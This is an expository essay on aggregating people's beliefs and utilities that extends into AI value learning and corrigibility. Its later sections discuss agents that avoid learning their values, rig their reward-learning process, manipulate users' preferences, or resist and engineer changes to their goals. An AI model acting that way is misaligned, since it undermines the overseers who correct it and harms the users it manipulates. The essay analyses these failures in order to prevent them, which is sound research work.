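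The argument fails if A and B have the same beliefs or the same utility function. With more people, other aggregates may exist when some people's beliefs or utilities are combinations of other people's.

The contradiction also disappears if the aggregate's utilities can depend on the state, as in the table above. Mongin accepts this, but objects that the aggregate then has no definite beliefs. We gave each state a probability of 0.5, but we could equally give state 1 a probability of 0.8, with utilities of (5.625, 3.75, 0.625) there and (2.5, 15, 22.5) in state 2. The bet is still worth 9, y is still worth 6, and every other choice stays the same. Mongin also tries a stricter theory, in which an agent's beliefs are inferred from what it would prefer if its probabilities were different. The impossibility then returns for any set of states in which people's utilities differ enough.

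### Spurious unanimity

The usual response is to question the Pareto condition. A and B both prefer the bet to y, but they wouldn't both prefer it if they agreed on the probability of state 1. If that probability is r, the bet is worth 10r to A and 10(1 − r) to B, which add up to 10, so they can't both exceed 6. At least one of them likes the bet only because of a mistaken forecast.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives a general form of this objection. Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions, separated by a river from a rich and fast-growing neighbour. An international organization would pay for a bridge, and everyone in the country wants it, but for different reasons. Some expect it to bring in foreign goods and sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest expect little traffic, so they think the bridge will add some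 convenience without disturbing a way of life they value.

Mongin argues that this agreement gives the organization no reason to build. A preference is not by itself a reason for an observer to rank one option above another, so the observer has to look at people's reasons, which here conflict. He does not conclude that the bridge is a bad idea or that anyone is irrational. The objection is hard to dismiss as a curiosity, because in Savage's framework any two people with different probabilities and opposite preferences about some pair of outcomes will agree spuriously in infinitely many cases.

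### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) make the same point in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* with two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, so each prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths. They can't both be right about that, and if they fight, their utilities sum to −4 whoever wins.

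Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the Pareto condition to options whose results depend only on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a linear combination of individual utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of individual probabilities. The coefficients for beliefs must add to 1, but they need not match those for utilities. Ruling out negative coefficients requires further conditions.

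A condition about events whose probabilities everyone agrees on also determines society's probabilities for other events, which is surprising. The proof starts with an event to which everyone gives a probability of one half. Everyone is indifferent between getting x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and getting y if it happens and x if it doesn't. Society must then be indifferent too, so unless it is indifferent between x and y themselves, it also gives the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this to all events. It needs states that we can divide as finely as we like, because with only our two states, A and B would agree about almost nothing.

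If society averages A's and B's beliefs equally, it gives each state a probability of 0.5. With the utility function (5, 6, 5), it values the bet at 5 and chooses y. The aggregate is still a single utility function, but it reverses a preference that A and B share. Howard Raiffa noticed in 1968 that all of a decision-maker's experts might prefer one option while their average beliefs and average utilities favoured another. He thought the decision-maker should follow the averages.

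There is more than one way to average beliefs, and simple averaging has a problem when new information arrives. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates it with another version of the duel, in which the second gentleman may have a superior weapon:

| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has the better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
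| Second gentleman's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Now they learn that there is no better weapon. If the group updates its average beliefs by Bayes' rule, the probability that the first gentleman is stronger becomes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If each man updates his own beliefs and we then average them, the probability is 0.72. With the utilities in Dietrich's example, the group favours the duel in the first case and opposes it in the second, so the group can't reliably carry out a plan.

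Dietrich proves that, given continuity and a very weak Pareto condition, a group avoids this only by averaging utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically. A geometric average raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to 1. Critch's adjustment also fixes the problem in the duel. The first gentleman gave the news a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so equal weights on their beliefs become 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 0.83 again. But the group must then remember the probability each man gave the news, whereas Dietrich's rule uses only their current preferences.

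Dietrich also objects that agreement about a probability can itself be spurious. A and B might both be 90 per cent sure of a good harvest, A because she expects rain and thinks rain helps, and B because he expects drought and thinks drought helps.

Mongin gives an example in which an observer should reject even a unanimous and well-founded belief. Two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, and see only their own. Someone who draws a white ball will think the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd, since the other ball is probably black. If both report this, an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the number is even. Any average of their probabilities would still wrongly make an odd number more likely. The problem disappears once the two people hear each other's reports, so it doesn't arise under Critch's assumption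 that the parties know each other's beliefs.

Separate averaging also depends on people having exact probabilities. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) considers people who have a range of probabilities and judge an option by its lowest expected utility over that range. Suppose A, B and the planner all think that either state could have any probability from 0 to 1. A and B then each value the bet at 0, and both prefer a fair coin toss between x and z, which is worth 5. But with equal weights the planner values both options at 5, and so is indifferent between them even though A and B both prefer the coin toss and all three have the same beliefs. The paper shows that this problem is general, so restricting the Pareto condition to shared beliefs doesn't solve it. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015)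 reaches a similar conclusion for another wide class of preferences.

### In defence of the bet

*Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) offers a compromise between the two ways of averaging. It requires society to share a unanimous preference for an option only when society also likes that option's result better in every state. The requirement doesn't apply to the bet, which A and B both prefer, because y is better in each state on the function (5, 6, 5). The resulting rule mixes the weighted sum of people's own expectations with an expectation based on society's beliefs and utilities. With weight α on the first part, the bet is worth 9α + 5(1 − α) and y is worth 6, so society takes the bet when α is above one quarter.

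Defenders of the bet can also say that Mongin's objection concerns an observer judging what is good for a group, whereas Critch's parties are making an agreement. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that citizens' decisions are legitimate because they made them. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem there too, but not one serious enough to cast doubt on the idea. Gilboa and colleagues likewise claim only that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

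Critch adds that if a shared machine turns down bets that both parties want, they may each build their own, which between rival states could mean an arms race. This is a good practical reason to let the parties bet, but there is still no single forecast by which the bet is better for both of them. The bet also requires a binding agreement. If state 2 occurs, A gets 0 from z and would rather have y, so A has a reason to interfere with the machine as soon as the state is known.

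## Weights that depend on how the world turns out

The agent that takes the bet gives A a weight of 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other. But it can't choose the state, so its actions don't change A's average weight. Many other weights do depend on the agent's actions. For example, if A's weight is A's share of all resources, an agent that moves resources to A also makes A's utility count for more.

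### A utility function that rewards changing the weights

With outcome-dependent weights, the combined utility of outcome o is

U(o) = w_A(o)u_A(o) + w_B(o)u_B(o)

If the description of an outcome includes whatever the weights depend on, such as who owns what, then the outcome determines the weights as well as the utilities. U(o) is then a single number, and the value of a lottery is the expected value of U. The agent still has one utility function, but the lottery's value is no longer a weighted average of A's and B's expected utilities.

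Suppose A ends up with everything in x, B ends up with everything in z, and they have equal shares in y:

| | x | y | z | Coin toss between x and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| u_B | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| U with equal fixed weights | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| U with weights equal to final shares | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The compromise y now ranks last, which could not happen with fixed weights. The agent also prefers the coin toss to y, although A and B both prefer y, so it violates the Pareto condition. For all three outcomes, U equals 30 − 2u_A − 2u_B, so the agent ranks lotteries over them as if it wanted A and B to do badly.

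The agent has no such wish. It favours outcomes where the person who is better satisfied also has most of the weight, and it will accept lower utilities to bring them about. Suppose one option is worth 8 to A and 2 to B and gives them equal weight, so it scores 5. Another is worth 7 to A and 1 to B but gives A all the weight, so it scores 7. The agent picks the second option, even though it is worse for both people.

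### Cake or death

Armstrong analysed an agent whose weights are probabilities. It is trying to learn which of several utility functions is correct, and what it learns depends on what it does. Write C(u) for the claim that u is the correct utility function, and e for the agent's evidence so far. The agent chooses the action a that maximizes

Σₒ p(o | e, a) [Σᵤ P(C(u) | o)u(o)]

Here an outcome is a whole history of the world, including any answers the agent hears. The weight on each utility function is the probability that it is correct, given that history.

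In Armstrong's example, which he based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, the agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The agent can bake one cake or kill three people. Before it acts, it can ask which utility function is correct, without penalty, and it will fully accept the answer.

Suppose the designers make a small mistake and use P(C(u) | e, a), the probability given the agent's present evidence and action, instead of P(C(u) | o). The agent doesn't know what the answer would be, so it gives each utility function a probability of one half whether or not it asks. If it doesn't ask, it kills three people, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake a cake, which it values at 0.5, or to kill three people, so asking has an expected value of 1. The agent therefore prefers not to ask.

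Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem. The agent judges its later actions by its present values, so it resists learning new ones. In effect, it has fixed weights of one half each, and if it asked, an agent with different weights would make its later decisions.

The correct formula avoids this. A cake counts for 1 in a world where the answer is "cake", and three deaths count for 3 in a world where the answer is "death". The forum post *Cake, or death!* calculates that asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

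In the sophisticated version, the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its weights stay at one half each and three deaths are worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask and kills three people. If the agent could instead bake three cakes or kill one person, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 points to ask, even though it already knows the answer.

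The weights cause the problem because they depend on the programmer's answer but not on knowledge of what that answer would be. A commenter on *Cake, or death!* prefers to describe a possible world by what would happen under each of the agent's strategies. A world where the programmer would say "cake" is then the same whether or not the agent asks. If cake has full weight in that world, three deaths are worth nothing there, and the agent has no reason to avoid asking.

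### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's remedy borrows a rule about evidence. Suppose an agent will learn the answer to a yes-or-no question that bears on a hypothesis h. If it updates by Bayes' rule, then

P(h | yes)P(yes) + P(h | no)P(no) = P(h)

so its later probability for h must equal its present one on average. Armstrong applies the same rule to values. For every utility function u and every action a, he requires that

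E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

where E is the average over what the agent might learn. He calls this conservation of expected ethics.

The agent can still change its mind under this condition. When it doesn't know the answer, asking moves the probability that cake is correct from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, which average to 0.5. In the sophisticated case, asking is certain to move it from 0.5 to 1, which the condition forbids. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already give cake a probability of 1. Weights equal to resource shares have the same problem, since choosing x makes A's weight 1 and choosing z makes it 0.

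However, an agent can satisfy conservation of expected ethics and still avoid learning. Suppose cake and death are equally likely to be the easier one to produce, and the agent will find out which is easier before it acts. It can then produce three of the easier one or only one of the other. With equal weights on the two values, it expects to produce three of the easier one, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose that if it asks, a reliable source will say that the correct value is the harder one. The agent would then produce just one, worth 1, so it prefers not to ask. Because cake and death are equally likely to be the harder one, the probability that each is the correct value stays at one half whether or not the agent asks, as the condition requires.

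What changes is the connection between values and facts. If cake turns out to be easy, its probability of being correct is 0 for an agent that asked and one half for an agent that didn't. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to cover every fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

An agent that meets this condition must already believe that cake is wrong if cake is easy to make. It would make the hard thing even if it didn't ask, so it gains nothing by not asking.

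Armstrong says he doesn't know how to build such an agent, and suspects that the condition may be too strong unless we restrict it to certain facts. The agent also asks about its own values only when the answer might improve its decisions. Designers could add a preference for learning values, but the agent might then avoid people likely to make it unlearn some of them.

He also proposes a cruder design that compensates the agent for changing its utility function. When it switches from u to v, its new score is v, minus what it expects to achieve under v, plus what it would have expected under u without the switch. If it expects 4 under v and would have expected 10 under u, the new score is v − 4 + 10, which it expects to equal 10, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. But until the switch it cares only about u, so it would accept any loss in v for the slightest gain in u.

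### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) developed these ideas into a general theory. In this framework, a reward function assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. The agent learns its reward function while trying to maximize it, and the learning process gives the probability of each reward function after each history.

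A learning process is uninfluenceable if the probabilities of the reward functions depend only on the environment, which the agent can't choose. The agent then only gathers evidence about which environment it is in. A process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does. Otherwise it is riggable.

In their main example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent and accepting the answer. The banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor reward function pays 1, so the child would rather hear "banker". The type of learning depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

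| What the child expects | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns the same fact from either one. If the child knows that they disagree, choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career. When their answers are independent, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But the parents may still disagree, and then the correct career is determined by which parent the child asks rather than by any earlier fact about the environment.

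Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The paper's central theorem is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, perhaps with a larger set of possible environments, that produces the same average reward function after every history. The same behaviour is therefore optimal under both processes.

But the reward functions in the new process may be strange. For the child with independent parents, the correct function when both would say "banker" becomes 3/2 of the banker function minus 1/2 of the doctor function. When the parents would disagree, it becomes half of each. A child who has heard the mother say "banker" thinks these two cases equally likely, and their average is the banker function. So we can always describe an unriggable agent as learning a fact, but it may not be the fact its designers had in mind.

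In a chess example, a coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent normally gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. The process is unriggable because the agent is equally likely to want White or Black to win whether or not it makes the swap. But it will make the swap and then lose on purpose, because that is much easier than winning. The case of the hard and easy options has the same structure.

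A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields 1. Yet asking the father is better under each reward function. The agent with resource-share weights made the same kind of mistake when it chose an option that was worse for both A and B.

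Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when the best policy would do this under some relabelling of the reward functions. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages. So even a riggable process that looks harmless would go wrong with some other rewards.

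All these agents still have a single combined reward function, but according to a footnote in the paper, we can't tell from this function whether the learning process is riggable. Someone who watched the child might conclude only that the child likes talking to the mother. To object to the child's behaviour, we have to know what the child was supposed to be learning.

### An experiment and a possible fix

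The paper tests the child's problem with software agents that learn by trial and error on a small grid. The father is one square from the start, and the mother is two squares away in the other direction. Money and a stethoscope lie on either side of the start, and each step subtracts 0.1 points. An ordinary agent accepts the answer of the first parent it visits, and gives the two careers equal weight if it visits neither. A second agent uses the answer the mother would give if it went straight to her, which the paper treats as correct.

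| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's best policy | Its average correct reward | Second agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, equally likely to be either | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

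When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent behaves like the agent that refuses to hear the word "cake". As long as it asks nobody, half its weight stays on the banker function, so it values going to the money at 4.9.

The second agent illustrates a fix that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If we instead tell it to maximize the reward that someone would have written if we had never turned it on, what it writes makes no difference. An envelope sealed an hour ago would also work, because its contents are fixed before the agent acts.

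The drawback is that people can't easily correct a mistake. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so people have to settle a great deal before the agent starts. They also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to work out what would have happened.

### When an agent can change people's preferences

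In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study machines that can change what people want. If a machine scores each moment by the preferences its user has at that moment, the user's new preferences get all the weight as soon as the machine has produced them. In one example, software can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores 100. Over more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is always to show them.

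The paper argues that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks have roughly this objective. It compares eight objectives and finds that each can either encourage influence that people wouldn't want or make the machine too cautious to be useful. The same numbers also fit a different story, in which the influence on Bob seems desirable, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which of his preferences should count.

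More recent papers have looked for ways to remove such incentives. Hudson (2025) explains in *Corrigibility Transformation* that an agent may interfere with people who try to update its goal, or hide information that would prompt them to try. The paper constructs goals that lead an agent to accept updates instead, and reports two gridworld experiments in which agents learned such goals.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) builds on earlier results showing that, under certain conditions, an agent that optimizes its current reward has no incentive to tamper with it. The method forecasts the effects of individual learning updates and uses those forecasts to filter the updates. Judging future behaviour by present values is useful here, but it also made the naive agent avoid a legitimate answer, so it can't be the whole solution for an agent that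 should accept corrections.

### Past, present and future selves

Choices can also change the values of the person who makes them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that we treat such a person as a group of past, present and future selves and average their utilities. If P(s) is the person's present probability for state s, the value of an action is

Σₛ P(s) [α₁(s)U₁(s) + … + αₙ(s)Uₙ(s)]

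where αᵢ(s) is the weight on self i in state s, and Uᵢ(s) is that self's utility for the state. A state includes the values the person will come to have, so an action can change the utility functions in the average as well as their weights. Pettigrew doesn't average beliefs, because he thinks a rational person's present beliefs already take proper account of what she expects to believe later.

In one of his examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. The conservation job is worth 6 to her past, present and future selves. The police job is worth 2 to her past and present selves, but it would change her values, and it would be worth 18 to her future self. With equal weights, the police job scores (2 + 2 + 18)/3 ≈ 7.3, which is higher than the conservation job's 6. It scores higher whenever her future self has a weight above one quarter.

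Pettigrew points out that the same arithmetic can justify learning to love an oppressive society instead of reforming it. Giving no weight to selves with immoral values would help here, but not in milder cases, where we might accuse someone of selling out. He therefore suggests giving a self more weight the closer its relevant values are to the person's present ones.

He supports this with Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who arranges to give his future estates to the peasants. The nobleman fears he will lose his ideals, so he makes his wife promise never to let him cancel the gift. Parfit thinks she should keep the promise even if her husband later asks her to break it, as though the older man had no authority to release her.

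Pettigrew applies the proposal to Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows he will later want his children to have the money. The more strongly the older Fernando wants this, the more his values differ from his present ones and the less weight they get. Pettigrew thinks the lower weight offsets the stronger preference, so an extreme future self can't dominate the decision. But this depends on how fast the weight falls. If Fernando's later utilities become a hundred times as large while their weight falls to a tenth, their influence still grows tenfold.

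The rule's advice may also depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. In Pettigrew's example, adopting a child is worth 2 to every self and not adopting is worth 1. But when he treats an introverted child and an extroverted child as separate possibilities, adopting scores 0. His calculation treats the two temperaments as equally likely even for a later self who has learned for certain which one the child has. If we use probabilities that match what the later selves learn, adopting scores 2 again.

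More generally, under Pettigrew's assumptions about learning, the two descriptions always agree if the weights are the same in every state. The worry is therefore serious only for weights that vary between states. Pettigrew responds by describing states in enough detail that no further detail would change any self's utilities.

### Agents that accept new goals

The philosopher Simon Goldstein uses Pettigrew's rule to design an AI system that lets people change its goal. The system has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 point, and will make 500 more if it keeps this goal. If people switch its goal to making staples, it will make 500 staples, each worth 10 points under the new goal. If the system uses only its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 1,000 and switching is worth 500, so it resists the switch. If it gives equal weight to its present and future goals, keeping the goal is still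 worth 1,000, but switching is worth (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750, so it accepts the switch.

This is still a single utility function, defined over outcomes that include the system's later goal. Switching scores higher only because the new goal assigns more than 3 points to each staple. If each staple were worth 1 point, switching would score 500 and the system would refuse. Goldstein accepts that people would have to "sweeten" the new goal in this way, and that the system would have to trust them to install it.

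But the system could also sweeten its own goal, for instance by giving itself 10 points for each paperclip, or manipulate people into doing so. One remedy is to give sweeter goals less weight. If λ is the weight on the present goal and X is the value of the staples under the new goal, the system is indifferent when

500λ + (1 − λ)X = 1,000

so λ = (X − 1,000)/(X − 500). This is about 0.89 when each staple is worth 10 points and 0.99 when it is worth 100. With these weights, the system has no reason to seek the change, but it has no reason to accept it either. The slightest inconvenience would make it refuse. If the new goal had any more weight, the system could again gain by bringing about the change itself.

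Goldstein's other remedy is to penalize effort. The system uses the average of its present and future goals only to judge actions that take little effort, measured perhaps by computation. It judges all other actions by its present goal alone. Accepting an offer is easy, while manipulating people into making one is usually hard, so the system has a reason to accept offers but not to manipulate people into making them. This works only if people can make unwanted changes difficult. Goldstein also acknowledges that a series of easy actions can add up to a difficult one, and that some easy actions might slightly raise the chance of a sweeter goal.

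He therefore suggests combining the two penalties, so that a new goal is only modestly attractive. Suppose the system gains 10 points from switching and loses 1 point for any action it takes. Accepting a reliable offer then gives it a net gain of 9 points, while manipulation that raises the chance of a switch by 5 percentage points gives it a net loss of half a point. The system would still manipulate people if it found an easy way to raise that chance by more than 10 percentage points.

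## Weights read off the initial state of the world

Outcome-dependent weights cause trouble because an agent can change them. One safeguard is to calculate the weights once, from the state of the world when the agent is set up, and keep them permanently, so that nothing the agent does afterwards can alter them. But people can often influence that state beforehand, and even if nobody tries to, everyone may expect to do worse than if the weights were the same whatever the initial state.

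Suppose the agent's weights are A's and B's shares of all resources at the start. As before, the agent chooses x when A's weight is above 0.6, z when it is below 0.4, and y in between.

| A's starting share | U(x) | U(y) | U(z) | Choice | Utility for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | z | 0, 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | y | 6, 6 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 6 | 3 | x | 10, 0 |

### A utility function for each start

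Once the start has happened, the weights are plain numbers and the average collapses into a single utility function, as it does with fixed weights. We can also combine all the rows of the table into one function of the starting state and the outcome together:

U(s₀, o) = w_A(s₀)u_A(o) + w_B(s₀)u_B(o)

If an outcome is a whole history of the world, it includes the initial state, so this is an ordinary utility function over outcomes. An agent that had to plan before learning the initial state could maximize the function's expected value. Since a plan can specify a separate choice for each initial state, the agent would make the choices shown in the table.

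So the agent never violates the axioms of expected utility. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, applies this kind of standard to arbitrators. He calls a way of settling bargaining problems rational if its choices in each problem are best under some ranking that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The ranking can differ between problems, so a rational arbitrator could favour A in one problem and B in the next.

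We can't tell from the combined function which start is better for anyone. We could double every number in one row of the table without changing any of the agent's choices. We have to go back to the utilities of A and B to see what is wrong with the rule.

### Worse for both before the start

Suppose A's share is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. The agent will then choose x or z, so A and B each expect a utility of 5. An agent with fixed equal weights would choose y in both cases and give each of them 6. Before they learn their shares, both would prefer the fixed weights.

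When A's share is 0.7, choosing x instead of y means A gains 4 points and B loses 6. When it is 0.3, choosing z instead of y means B gains 4 and A loses 6. A and B are each as likely to lose 6 as to gain 4, so each loses 1 point on average. The agent approves of both choices only because it weights A's points more than twice as heavily as B's in the first case and less than half as heavily in the second.

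The two starts don't have to be equally likely. If A has an 80 per cent chance of starting with a weight of 0.7, A expects 8 under the rule and B expects 2. A would now refuse y, but both would still prefer a lottery with a 55 per cent chance of x and a 45 per cent chance of y, whatever the start. It is worth 8.2 to A and 2.7 to B.

This is an instance of a general result. A rule is ex ante Pareto-efficient if, before anyone knows the facts, no other rule would give someone a higher expected utility without giving someone else a lower one. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, a rule for choosing on a group's behalf is ex ante Pareto-efficient if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with one set of weights. The reason is the frontier result from Harsanyi's setting, that an efficient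 rule must maximize λ_A times A's overall expected utility plus λ_B times B's, for some λ_A and λ_B. That total is a sum over the possible starts, with the same λ_A and λ_B in every term. So, ties aside, a rule is not efficient if its weights differ between starts by enough to change the choice.

*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson 1981) reached a similar conclusion from a condition called linearity. In Peitler's explanation of a later version, an arbitrator who doesn't yet know which problem will arise plans a result for each one, and the average of these results must be what the arbitrator would choose in the average problem. Myerson proved that any linear and Pareto-optimal rule must be utilitarian. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that, for two people, the rules that qualify are those that also break ties in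 an egalitarian way. In our example, A and B can reach the same pairs of utilities at either start, so the average problem is the same problem. The planned results (10, 0) and (0, 10) average to (5, 5), which is worse for both than (6, 6), which is also available.

A and B can't repair the loss after the start. If A has started with 0.7, A prefers x to y and has no reason to agree to a change. The rule is efficient from this later point of view because, with positive weights, it always chooses a Pareto-optimal option. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) treats this kind of efficiency as indispensable when people can renegotiate, because they won't accept a procedure if they know they may later abandon its recommendation.

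The same paper objects that judging rules by people's expectations in advance neglects fairness within each player, between the positions that player might end up in. If A has started with 0.7, A loses 4 points under fixed equal weights, and would have received the compensating gain only by starting with 0.3. The objection is serious if the start has already happened, but it has less force if A and B are choosing a rule while both starts are still possible, since each can then decide whether the risk is worth taking.

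The argument also assumes that A and B agree on the probabilities. If each is 90 per cent sure of starting with the larger share, each expects 9 under the rule and so prefers it to y. The bet on the weather works the same way. Critch showed that fixed weights are not generally Pareto-optimal for people with different beliefs.

Waiting for the facts can be a mistake even for people who want the starting position to matter. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) describes a condition on bargaining rules under which people who don't know what will happen if they fail to agree never do worse by settling immediately, based on their expected payoffs, than by waiting to find out. The same reasoning applies to resource shares here. A's expected share is 0.5, and an agent that used this number to set the weights would choose y, which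 is better for both people than measuring the shares later.

### Competing for a better start

Suppose A and B have equal shares today and someone will measure the shares tomorrow. If A can raise A's share from 0.5 to just above 0.6 before then, the agent will choose x instead of y, which raises A's utility from 6 to 10 and lowers B's from 6 to 0. A would give up almost 4 points of utility to make this happen, and B would give up almost 6 to prevent it.

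Suppose A and B can each make an effort that lowers their own utility by 3 points. If only one of them does, the shares move far enough to change the agent's choice. If both do, the shares stay equal. The table lists A's utility first, then B's.

| | B does nothing | B makes the effort |
|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| A makes the effort | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

A is better off making the effort whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both make it and end up with 3 each, half of what they would have had if neither had. A coin toss between x and z would have given them an average of 5 each. If the effort took 5 points from whoever made it, it would benefit A only if B made it too. A would then get 1 instead of 0, but if B did nothing, A would get 5 instead of 6. Even then, each might make the effort out of fear that the other will.

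With only three outcomes, A benefits from a larger weight only when the weight crosses a threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.59 gains A nothing, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 gains A 4 points. If A and B could reach every point on a smooth frontier, every small increase in A's weight would help A a little.

Bargaining creates a similar incentive. According to *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, under the standard bargaining solutions, raising a player's payoff from failing to agree never worsens the agreement that player gets and may improve it. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, assume that the terms of an agreement depend on how an open conflict would have ended. If that is right, a party can benefit from preparing for a conflict even if it never happens.

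Even with fixed weights, people can manipulate the outcome by lying about their utilities. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* shows that if utilities run from 0 to 1 and no single person has all the weight, people have a reason to report 1 for their best option and 0 for their worst, even if their true utilities are less extreme. On our scale from 0 to 10, suppose A's true utilities for x, y and z are 7, 6 and 3. With equal weights, the averages are 3.5, 6 and 6.5, so the agent chooses z. If A reports 10, 6 and 0 instead, the averages are 5, 6 and 5, so the agent chooses y and A gets 6 instead of 3.

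Initial-state weights leave this incentive in place and add an incentive to compete for resources. They are also likely to be more wasteful, since A lost nothing by exaggerating in the example, while competing can use up much of the resources at stake.

### Joining late

People can also influence the weights by choosing when to join. Suppose a coalition admits members one at a time, and each time averages its current utility function equally with the newcomer's. Two founders start with a weight of 1/2 each. When a third member joins, she gets 1/2 and the founders keep 1/4 each. Once there are ten members, the last to join has a weight of 1/2 and each founder has 1/512. Everyone would therefore prefer to join last, and if they all wait, the coalition never forms.

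The coalition can avoid this by resetting all members to equal weights whenever someone joins, but this disadvantages anyone who was generous before joining. Suppose B has come to care about A's interests as much as B's own, so B's utility function is (5, 6, 5) instead of (0, 6, 10). Averaging it equally with A's (10, 6, 0) gives (7.5, 6, 2.5), and the coalition chooses x. A's original utility function has an effective weight of three quarters. The choice is worse for B than y even by B's new utility function, which values x at 5 and y at 6.

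One can reply that someone who cares about others should get less weight for her private interests, because the coalition already gives her part of what she wants when it helps them. This seems right if her concern for others is simply one of her values. But people who know the rule in advance have a reason to put off becoming generous until they have joined.

### Choosing what to measure

The people who design the rule can choose which facts determine the weights, so they may not need to change the world. Suppose A owns 70 per cent of the land, half of the money and 30 per cent of the livestock. Weights based on land select x, those based on money select y, and those based on livestock select z. A designer who wants A to win can propose land and present it as a neutral measure of wealth. Such weights are self-serving, because the rule favours the people who set it.

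Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help to detect them, because all three proposals satisfy its conditions. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that the theorem leaves open how to choose the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* raises a similar worry about a method by the economist Yves Sprumont, in which a planner's ranking depends on a set of relevant outcomes. Since the method doesn't determine which outcomes are relevant, the planner could justify almost any decision by selecting a suitable set.

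This can happen without dishonesty. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers people who can't communicate but try to serve a common compromise utility function, each hoping that others who reason the same way will too. They have to rely on rules of thumb, and the post warns against "superrationalizing", which means following a different rule from the one you think you are following.

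It describes two imaginary groups. The Straightforwardists have popular priorities, so they are content with a crude rule of doing whatever helps many value systems. The Complicatedists have unusual priorities, so they think everyone should take special care not to neglect minorities. Each group believes it has found a general rule, but its own position guided it there, so it can't expect people in other positions to arrive at the same rule.

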